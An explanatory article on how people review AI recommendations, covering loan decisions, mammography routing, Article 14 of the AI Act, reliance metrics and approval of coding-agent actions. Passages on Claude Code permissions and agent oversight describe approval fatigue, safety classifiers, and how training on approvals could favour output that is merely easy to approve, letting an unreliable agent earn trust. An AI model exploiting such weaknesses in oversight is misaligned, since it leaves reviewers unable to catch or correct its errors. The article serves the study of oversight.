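# Interfaces for reviewing AI recommendations: comparison, adjustment and feedback

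## What a review interface does and how its effect is measured

A review interface is the screen on which a person, the *reviewer*, checks a decision proposed by an AI system, the *recommendation*. The recommendation can be a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a draft text. The reviewer accepts, changes or rejects it and is responsible for the result.

A bank customer applies for a loan of €5,000. A model reads his income, debts and payment history and recommends refusal. A loan officer sees the recommendation next to his documents and notices that the model has counted a car loan he paid off last month. She approves the application, and the bank's software stores the model's answer, her answer and perhaps a line with her reason. Other review interfaces follow some version of the same loop: case (here, the loan application), recommendation, review, decision and record. The designer has choices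 at every step, such as whether the file reaches an officer at all, whether she sees the model's answer before or after she forms her own, whether she can correct the debt figure and run the model again, and whether anyone tells her a year later that the customer repaid.

### Why a person stays in the loop

The simplest reason to have people review AI recommendations is that AI systems make mistakes and people catch some of them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which operators did so, but it also raises an objection. Companies build many of these systems hoping to outperform human experts, and those same experts then become the overseers. If a model is better than a loan officer at judging loans, it is far from clear that she can tell which of its answers are bad.

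Responsibility is a separate reason for human review that does not depend on accuracy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that human experts, unlike algorithms, can bear legal and ethical responsibility. This reason alone would justify having an officer sign whatever the model proposes. However, the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

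Laws in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), though in less specific terms than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

### What Article 14 asks, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text, which requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, read the output correctly and stay aware of her tendency to rely on it too much. She must be free to ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and she needs a stop button or something like it. For remote biometric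 identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers that disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

It is easy to check that an interface has an override button, but much harder to establish whether the officer uses it on the right files. Article 14 of the AI Act sets no error rate for the officer to meet, and *How to Test for Compliance* makes the general point that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle such a requirement. Under the Act, providers must enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this focus on providers does too little about design and context, which also cause the bias.

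The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed it. The duty will now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. Both the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give these dates. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment as an Annex III use, so the 2027 date would apply to the loan officer's system.

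Systems already on the market are mostly exempt from these requirements unless someone significantly modifies them, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. The cut-off date for the exemption is slightly unclear. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, ties it to the new start dates, while the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still give 2 August 2026. If the amended text governs, a private bank could install a scoring system in November 2027 and not have to meet the requirements, provided nobody significantly modifies it.

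### Overreliance, underreliance and what lies behind them

*Overreliance* means accepting a recommendation that is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. *Underreliance* means rejecting a recommendation that is right. Both terms describe a person's actions rather than their trust in the model, so an officer who distrusts the model but accepts its wrong answer to clear her queue has still overrelied.

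Two tendencies can push a reviewer towards the AI's answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information that is available and correct. For example, the officer may follow the AI's recommendation to refuse a customer even though the file contains proof that he paid off his car loan. *Anchoring* is the influence of a first answer on later judgment, whether or not that answer comes from a machine. If the officer sees a risk score of 70 before she opens the file, her own estimate may settle near 70 even though she believes she is judging afresh. One of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed was designed to study anchoring. Some participants saw a tool's prediction about an offender at once, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it.

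Article 14 names automation bias but has no matching clause on underreliance, which may be the bigger problem, at least for simple tasks. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 yes/no judgments on subjects including skin lesions, colonoscopy images, deepfakes and rearrest. In about 21% of cases, the AI contradicted a person and was right, and people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In about 13%, it contradicted them and was wrong, and they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Underreliance therefore led to roughly 14 wrong decisions in every 100, compared with fewer than 3 for overreliance. However, from the rearrest experiment, Berger and colleagues used only the people who had made a prediction before seeing the AI's answer. This may overstate underreliance, because people who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it.

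Two further terms describe how the person and AI perform as a pair, rather than a single decision. *Augmentation* means that the pair does better than the person alone. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. When the AI performs better than the person, a bank can easily have augmentation without synergy. Berger and colleagues consider it still largely unknown when combinations achieve synergy.

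### A thousand loans

Suppose a bank asks a loan officer and a model to judge whether the customer repaid each of 1,000 old loans, for which it already knows the answers. Working alone, the officer gets 800 right and the model gets 850. If their errors are independent, meaning the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the officer is, both are right on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the loans. The shares where only one is right, or neither is, can be calculated the same way.

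| Who is right when working alone | Loans | Right after review |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 680 | 680 |
| Only the AI | 170 | 170*a* |
| Only the reviewer | 120 | 120*s* |
| Neither | 30 | 0 |

Here *a* is the share of the 170 loans on which the reviewer accepts the AI's answer over her own, and *s* is the share of the 120 on which she keeps her own. The joint score is 680 + 170*a* + 120*s*. Like the equivalent formula in Berger and colleagues, it assumes that she never abandons an answer she shares with the AI. The maximum is therefore 970, because she and the AI give the same wrong answer on the last 30 loans, and nothing on the screen indicates an error.

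With *a* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.4, the score is 680 + 136 + 48 = 864, which is higher than the AI's 850. With *a* = 0.7, it is 680 + 119 + 48 = 847, which is lower. The second officer still improves on her own 800, so this is augmentation, but the bank would have made three fewer mistakes by using the AI alone.

Each time the officer overrides a wrong recommendation, she adds one correct decision to the AI's 850, and each time she overrides a right one, she loses one. The first officer has 48 good overrides and 34 bad ones; the second has 48 good and 51 bad. Synergy therefore requires 120*s* to exceed 170(1 − *a*). An officer who can't tell good advice from bad, and accepts the AI's recommendation in a fixed share of conflicts at random, will get between 800 and 850 decisions right whatever the share, so she can't beat the AI.

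| Reviewer | *a* | *s* | Right after review | Final decisions that match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the AI in every conflict | 0 | 1 | 800 | 710 |
| Accepts the AI in every conflict | 1 | 0 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Second officer | 0.7 | 0.4 | 847 | 901 |
| First officer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 864 | 918 |
| Average rates from Berger and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.80 | 834 | 792 |
| Resolves every conflict correctly | 1 | 1 | 970 | 880 |

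This ceiling assumes that the officer and the model make errors independently, and it is lower if they tend to be wrong about the same loans. If their accuracies stayed the same but both were wrong on 100 loans instead of 30, the ceiling would drop to 900. Errors do seem to overlap in practice. In Berger and colleagues' data, when one person had disagreed with an incorrect AI recommendation, a second person who judged the case independently agreed with the AI slightly more than half the time.

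### What agreement, trust and accuracy hide

The last column of the table is the agreement rate, which a bank can calculate from its logs without knowing any correct answers. It is nearly useless as a measure of good review. The perfect reviewer matches the AI on 880 loans, fewer than the first officer's 918. The same agreement rate can also produce very different scores. An officer who matches the AI on 918 loans has accepted its answer in 208 of the 290 conflicts. Depending on which 208 she accepted, her score could be as high as 932 or as low as 768, which is worse than working alone. The switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's, has the same defect.

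For numerical estimates, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance from a person's initial estimate to the AI's figure that the person moves. If a credit officer would set a limit of €4,000, sees that the model recommends €6,000 and settles on €5,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. It doesn't measure whether she should have moved at all.

Trust ratings come from asking people how much they trust the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, give two reasons why these ratings do not correspond to good reliance. People can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, and they may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. Ibrahim and colleagues add that time pressure and workload also drive reliance. A change to the interface could therefore raise trust ratings without changing any decisions.

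Average accuracy at least measures what the bank cares about, but it misleads in two ways. First, a score of 847 looks like a success next to the officer's own 800, and a study that never reports the AI's score alone will present it as one. Second, an average doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. The first officer scores 864 while accepting 72 wrong recommendations and rejecting 34 right ones. Another could get the same score while accepting 4 wrong ones and rejecting 102 right ones. Advice to be more sceptical might help the first officer but would very likely hurt the second.

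Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. The tie-break procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, but about 12 points less accurate in the cases where the AI was wrong. A bank that is mainly worried about the model's rare failures would want the second figure too.

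Raees and Papangelis reviewed how researchers measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that judged this from people's actual decisions. They excluded studies that had only ratings of trust or confidence, though 20 of the 22 also collected ratings of some kind. Sixteen of the studies report accuracy, 13 report overreliance and only 8 report underreliance. The definitions also vary. An older approach counts every case in which both the AI and the final decision were wrong as overreliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake unaided. A newer one, which the review traces to Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, includes only cases where the person's initial decision conflicts with the AI's recommendation. Its two measures, *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*, are the *a* and *s* of the loan example.

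The two methods give different underreliance rates for the first officer, who rejected 34 right recommendations. The older method divides by all 850 right recommendations and gives 4%, while the newer one divides by the 170 on which she had started out wrong and gives 20%. Anyone comparing two studies therefore needs to check the denominator first. The newer method seems better for judging an interface, because it leaves out cases where the reviewer already agreed with the AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also uses a related measure alongside these two, accuracy on the conflicts alone. The first officer gets 184 of 290 conflicts right, or 63%, compared with 59% for an officer who always followed the AI.

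A drawback of *a* and *s* is that they require a first answer from the reviewer. In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided, saw the AI's answer and could then revise. Asking for that first answer is itself a kind of *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes the reviewer think before accepting, so the best measurements come largely from one style of interface. They also come mostly from novices, whom 20 studies used, and 7 studies used a simulated AI. Neither *a* nor *s* has an obvious meaning for draft letters or summaries, which can be partly right or have no single correct version.

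### Sensitivity and criterion

A low *a* can have two different causes. The officer may be unable to tell good recommendations from bad, or she may tell them apart fairly well but be too reluctant to defer to the AI. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and Berger and colleagues adapted it to advice-taking.

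The idea is that each conflict leaves the reviewer with an impression of how sound the AI's answer looks. Right answers look sounder on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of their spread. The *criterion*, *c*, is the line she draws: above it she accepts, below it she keeps her own answer. To estimate them, let *H*, the hit rate, be the share of right recommendations that she accepts in conflicts, and *F*, the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong ones that she accepts. In the loan example *H* = *a* and *F* = 1 − *s*. Then

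*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.8) = 0.84. A *d′* of zero means that she accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive *c* means that she leans towards rejecting advice, a negative *c* that she leans towards accepting it. (Some authors treat the AI's error as the signal, so that a "hit" means catching a mistake. This leaves *d′* unchanged and flips the sign of *c*.)

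The first officer, with *H* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.6, has *d′* = 0.59 and *c* = −0.55. The average rates from Berger and colleagues, taken at face value, are *H* = 0.34 and *F* = 0.20, which give *d′* = 0.43 and *c* = +0.63. A reviewer with these rates is worse at spotting errors than the first officer, is strongly reluctant to give way, and scores 834. If her *d′* stays the same and her criterion *c* moves to −0.63, *a* becomes 0.80, *s* becomes 0.34, and her score rises to about 857, which is above the AI's 850. In this example, the reviewer can reach synergy by giving way more often, without getting any better at spotting errors. The same shift could lower her score if the model were weaker than she is.

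The ten datasets contain examples of both problems. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time, close to chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. According to Berger and colleagues' analysis, the advised group would have matched or beaten the tie-break procedure just by taking more of the AI's advice. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their criterion was already close to neutral, so only a large gain in sensitivity could have closed the gap with the tie-break procedure.

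A screen can change either quantity. A banner that urges caution may make an officer reject more recommendations, right and wrong alike, which changes only *c*. To raise *d′*, the screen has to help her notice what separates a bad recommendation from a good one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists obstacles to this, including poor interface design, badly placed cues and too little time to see them. The loan officer's cue was a single line in the payment history, and it helped only because she read that far.

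## Deciding which cases a person sees

Reading that far down a file takes time. A larger lender might receive 2,000 applications a day and employ four officers, each with six hours for reviewing. If the officers look at every application, they have about 43 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, they can check 360 a day, or 18% of the applications.

The number of errors the officers catch depends heavily on which 360 applications they check. Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of the 2,000 applications, and an officer who properly checks a wrong recommendation catches the error 70% of the time. A random 360 would contain about 18 of the errors, and the officers would catch about 13. If the bank's software can rank the applications so that the top 360 contain 60 of the errors, the same officers would catch 42 in the same hours.

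Officers also overturn some correct recommendations. If they overturn 10% of the correct ones they check, ranked review reverses 30 good decisions a day but still leaves the bank with 12 fewer mistakes than no review. Random review reverses 34 and leaves it with over 20 more mistakes than no review. Skimming all 2,000 files could in principle beat both, but to match ranked review, the officers would have to catch 42 of the 100 errors at 43 seconds a file while overturning fewer than 2% of the 1,900 correct recommendations.

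### What hurry does to a reviewer

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells, which pathologists normally do by eye. Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, the same 20 with an AI's estimate shown. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for direct DNA sequencing.

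In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), a participant who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate, which the study counts as automation bias. In 29 other cases, a participant who had been wrong alone ended up right after seeing a correct AI estimate. Automation bias occurred equally often with and without the countdown (19 cases each), but the countdown made the resulting errors larger, averaging 28 percentage points rather than 19. Participants also moved further towards the AI's figure with the countdown.

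The denominator of the 7% includes every aided estimate, even those where the AI was right, so wrong advice overturned more than 7% of the correct judgments it contradicted. However, some of these changes may be due to chance, because a person who judges the same image twice may cross the 25% line without any advice, and nobody repeated the task without the AI. On average, the AI helped, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

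For a yes/no decision such as a loan, only the frequency of errors matters. The experiment found no effect of time pressure on that frequency, but it was too small to rule one out. Rosbach and colleagues add that pathologists usually feel time pressure from a long queue of cases, and a countdown may not reproduce that pressure.

### Routing and deferral

A *routing* rule decides which cases a person reviews and how closely. The simplest kind selects cases by what is at stake. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. A bank could likewise send every loan above €50,000 to an officer, whatever the model recommends.

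Another version orders applications by the AI's uncertainty, so officers start with those on which the model's confidence is lowest. This only requires the scores to be in the right order. If the bank also wants to account for the size of each loan, the scores need good *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. If a wrong answer loses the whole sum, a €5,000 loan with a 20% chance of a wrong answer has an expected loss of €1,000. A €50,000 loan with a 5% chance has an expected loss of €2,500 and should go to an officer first, even though the model is more confident about it.

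Neither version considers whether the officer would do any better. A *deferral* rule, which hands a case to a person to decide, should. Let *m* be the chance that the model is right on a case, *r* the chance that the officer is right, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *k* the cost of her time. Handing over the case pays when

(*r* − *m*)*L* > *k*.

Suppose *L* = €1,000 and *k* = €5. On one application, the model and the officer each have a 60% chance of being right because the applicant has hardly any financial history, so her review gains nothing. On another, the model has an 85% chance and the officer 95%, because the file includes a letter from an employer that the model cannot read. Her review of that application saves €100 on average. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send her the first application and leave the second to the model.

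Estimating *r* is difficult because the bank needs enough past cases that officers judged without seeing the model's answer to tell which kinds of file they are good at. If it has stored only decisions made when officers could see the recommendation, it can't separate the officer's skill from the model's.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening is the strongest large-scale test of routing. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries don't have enough radiologists to keep this up. The work is also repetitive, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes readers going through hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer.

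Sweden's MASAI trial compared this double reading with a system in which an AI risk score from 1 to 10 determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University explains that the AI also marked suspicious findings on the images.

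*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, each mammogram was read about 1.1 times instead of twice, so roughly one in eight went to a second reader. Radiologists in the AI group still found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false positives. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the gain was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

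Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not necessarily benefit patients. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women.

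| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes and rates in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* correspond to interval cancers in about 82 women in the AI-supported group and 93 in the comparison group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 meets that criterion, but the result doesn't establish that interval cancers fell. The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but it partly repeats the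 earlier result because it includes the extra cancers found at screening.

This is good evidence that a screening programme can save a large share of its readers' time without missing more cancers. It is less informative about leaving cases out of review, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The effect of routing also can't be separated from the effect of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both.

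An AI score can also increase the number of cases that people review. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score then sent the case to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that offered places to women whose mammograms had been read as negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. A bank could similarly take a second look at loans its staff had already approved, as well as those they had refused.

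### Grouping, summaries and alerts

Routing leaves the four-minute check as it is. A bank can also try to get more out of each minute.

One way is to group similar cases. If the model misreads a new payslip format, the same mistake may affect dozens of applications, and an officer who sees them together can spot the pattern and correct them all. Similarly, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that an AI agent complete a logical unit of work and then show the reviewer all its changes at once. Grouping works badly when the cases only look alike. If an officer checks two applications before approving a group of ten, and one of the ten is wrong, she has an 80% chance of missing it.

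Summaries that open into detail save time by letting the officer read the full file only when something looks wrong. She first sees the recommendation and the few facts behind it. If the summary takes one minute and she spends another four on 30% of the files, the average falls to 2.2 minutes, and the team can cover about 650 applications a day instead of 360. This works only if the summary shows enough for her to notice when something is wrong. If it lists the car loan as an open debt but omits the line showing it was paid off, she has no reason to look further. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summary of its work against the raw log.

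A more sensitive alarm misses fewer errors but interrupts people more often for nothing. A sensitive alarm might flag 80 of the lender's 100 errors and 10% of the 1,900 right recommendations, which makes 270 alerts a day, 30% of them justified. A stricter alarm might flag 60 errors and 2% of the right recommendations, which makes 98 alerts, 61% of them justified. If the officers catch 70% of the flagged errors with either alarm, they catch 56 with the sensitive one and 42 with the stricter one. But if the false alarms make them careless and their catch rate with the sensitive alarm drops below 52.5%, they catch more with the stricter one. Whether fewer but better alerts are preferable therefore depends on how quickly people stop paying attention.

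### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, provides some figures on that. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. (It may also be that plans are more a matter of taste.)

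Most commands are harmless, so a 97% agreement rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading what they approve, though testers who had got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

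An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers blocked only 6 that it had let through, so together they would have blocked 943. These are a vendor's own figures, published to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose would probably do better. Even so, the testers' 5% block rate is so low that asking for approval each time looks like a poor safeguard.

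Many users had already reduced the number of requests on their own. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

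The classifier is part of a routing system called auto mode. Auto mode allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later. The classifier examines everything else. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user.

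Anthropic also reported that reducing false alarms led to more missed dangers, as with the lender's alarms. A fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The figure for misses is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

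Mitchell and colleagues think that fatigue is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than a person can follow, so she starts approving by habit. Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice at it and becomes worse at recognising mistakes. If the developer then treats her approvals as a sign of success and trains the system on them, training favours output that is easy to approve. They connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

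One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but argue that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or no longer knows the work. They would therefore limit what an agent may do alone, automate checks that need no judgment, and give reviewers breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

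The approval figures support the first step of this argument. The later steps have weaker support, because much of the evidence for lost skill comes from other uses of AI or from people's own reports, and Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential". The Singapore Consensus makes the popular suggestion of relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. But if reliability means a long record of approved actions, and users approve 97% of requests with little attention, an unreliable agent could earn the same record.

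### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

At software companies, a colleague usually reviews an engineer's code before it goes into the product. The engineer submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes, and the reviewer comments, asks for corrections or approves it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

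They roughly did so after ten months. Because more people were also submitting code, the total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People wrote at least one review comment on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

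The percentages understate the growth in pull requests that no person reviewed. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number without human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers' capacity for careful review apparently stayed fixed as the amount of code grew.

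It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A company that reviews less code may also find fewer reasons to undo it.

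The company ended up routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. He and his colleagues advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that nobody reads. Without that decision, a change to the payment system may be approved unread, just like a corrected typo.

### Where routing fails

Ranking cases by the AI's uncertainty can't find errors that the AI makes with confidence. In the lender's case, 40 of the 100 errors are in the 1,640 applications that no officer opens. Mammography has the same problem. *Performance across different versions* reports that, on Norwegian mammograms, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% of interval cancers would have gone to a single reader.

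More human attention would not have caught all of those cases. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine 119 mammograms from women later diagnosed with interval cancer. In 69% of them, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. No routing rule can therefore prevent every error, because some are undetectable to both the AI and the reviewer in the material they have.

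The usual protection for the rest is a random sample. The lender could reserve 36 of its 360 daily reviews for applications that the ranking would have left out. This would reduce the errors it catches by at most about four a day. Over 20 working days, the sample would cover 720 files, about 18 of them with errors. That is enough for the lender to estimate how many errors its ranking misses, and perhaps to see what kind of file it misses.

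Rare errors are harder to catch, because a ranking learned from past mistakes has few examples of them and a random sample finds them slowly. If one of the 1,640 unopened applications each day contains a particular serious error, 36 random checks a day will find one about once every 46 working days. Where a rare mistake would be very harmful, it makes more sense to send every case of that type to a person, whatever the score. But the reviewer will approve nearly all of them, which recreates the conditions for approval fatigue.

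A good ranking also gives officers a harder and less typical set of applications. The model is right on 95% of all applications but on only 83% of the 360 that reach the officers. An officer who knows the model only from those files may underestimate it and start rejecting more of its correct answers. Harder files also take longer to review. If they take six minutes each instead of four, the team can review 240 a day, not 360. Officers see fewer ordinary applications to compare the unusual ones with, too. The random files help a little, since the model will have judged nearly all of them correctly.

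## When the AI's answer appears, and what the reviewer must do first

The bank has to decide when the loan officer sees the model's answer. The software can show it as soon as she opens the file, after she has entered her own decision, when she asks for it, or after a fixed delay. The choice affects how strongly the recommendation anchors her, how long each file takes, and whether the bank has a record of what she thought before seeing it.

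| Sequence | Anchoring on the AI | Time | Record of her own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Strongest, because she reads the file already knowing the answer | Usually least | None |
| Reviewer first, then AI | None on her first answer, though she may then cling to it | A second look whenever the two disagree | One for every file |
| AI on request | None until she asks | Depends on how often she asks | Only if she must enter an answer before asking |
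| AI after a delay | Weaker if she uses the delay to think | Up to the length of the delay | None, unless she writes it down |

How much working time is lost to a delay before the AI's answer appears depends on what the reviewer does while waiting. A 30-second wait on each of the lender's 360 daily reviews uses up three of the team's 24 working hours if the officers sit idle, but none if they read the file in the meantime.

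With a record of first answers, the bank can calculate *a* and *s* and set a deferral rule. However, an officer who knows that the model's answer is one click away may rush her first answer, and the record will then understate her skill.

### How much the order changes

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI's estimate appeared together with the image. The average weight of advice was 0.51, meaning that participants' final estimates were, on average, about halfway between their earlier unaided estimates and the AI's. Participants moved towards the AI's estimate whether that made their own better or worse.

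Everyone in that experiment who got advice saw it at the start. *First Impressions* (2026) varied the order in which shoppers read an AI summary and some user reviews of products. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came first, while the user reviews had the same influence in either position. Product ratings have no correct answer, so this study doesn't show which order leads to better decisions. It does suggest that a summary placed above the loan documents could influence how the officer reads them.

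In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the timing of the AI's answers with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight entered provisional answers, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. In both groups, a red triangle marked any finding to which the AI gave a confidence of 60% or more.

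That threshold is a good test of anchoring, because a finding at 59% should look much like one at 61% on the X-ray. Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The triangle influenced both groups, but the AI-first group more. This difference came mostly from less serious findings. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, the two groups agreed with it almost equally often (67% and 65%).

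Stronger anchoring made little difference to accuracy. The AI-first group was right on 91% of findings and the answer-first group on 90%, while the AI alone was right on 94%. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, the AI-first group was correct slightly more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With only 19 participants, differences this small may be due to chance.

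Answering first didn't take longer, either. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied widely. But the answer-first group hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They also rated the AI as less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

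If the loan officer switched to the model's answer in a random 5% of the cases where they disagreed, she would get about 803 of the thousand loans right. She gets 800 right on her own and the model gets 850, so the bank would be paying for a model that barely improved her decisions.

### The original cognitive forcing experiment

Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgments. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea, called cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They argue that people avoid the effort of checking every recommendation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of it. Cognitive forcing is meant to break this habit at the moment of decision.

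In one study, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave advice and identified the right ingredient on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

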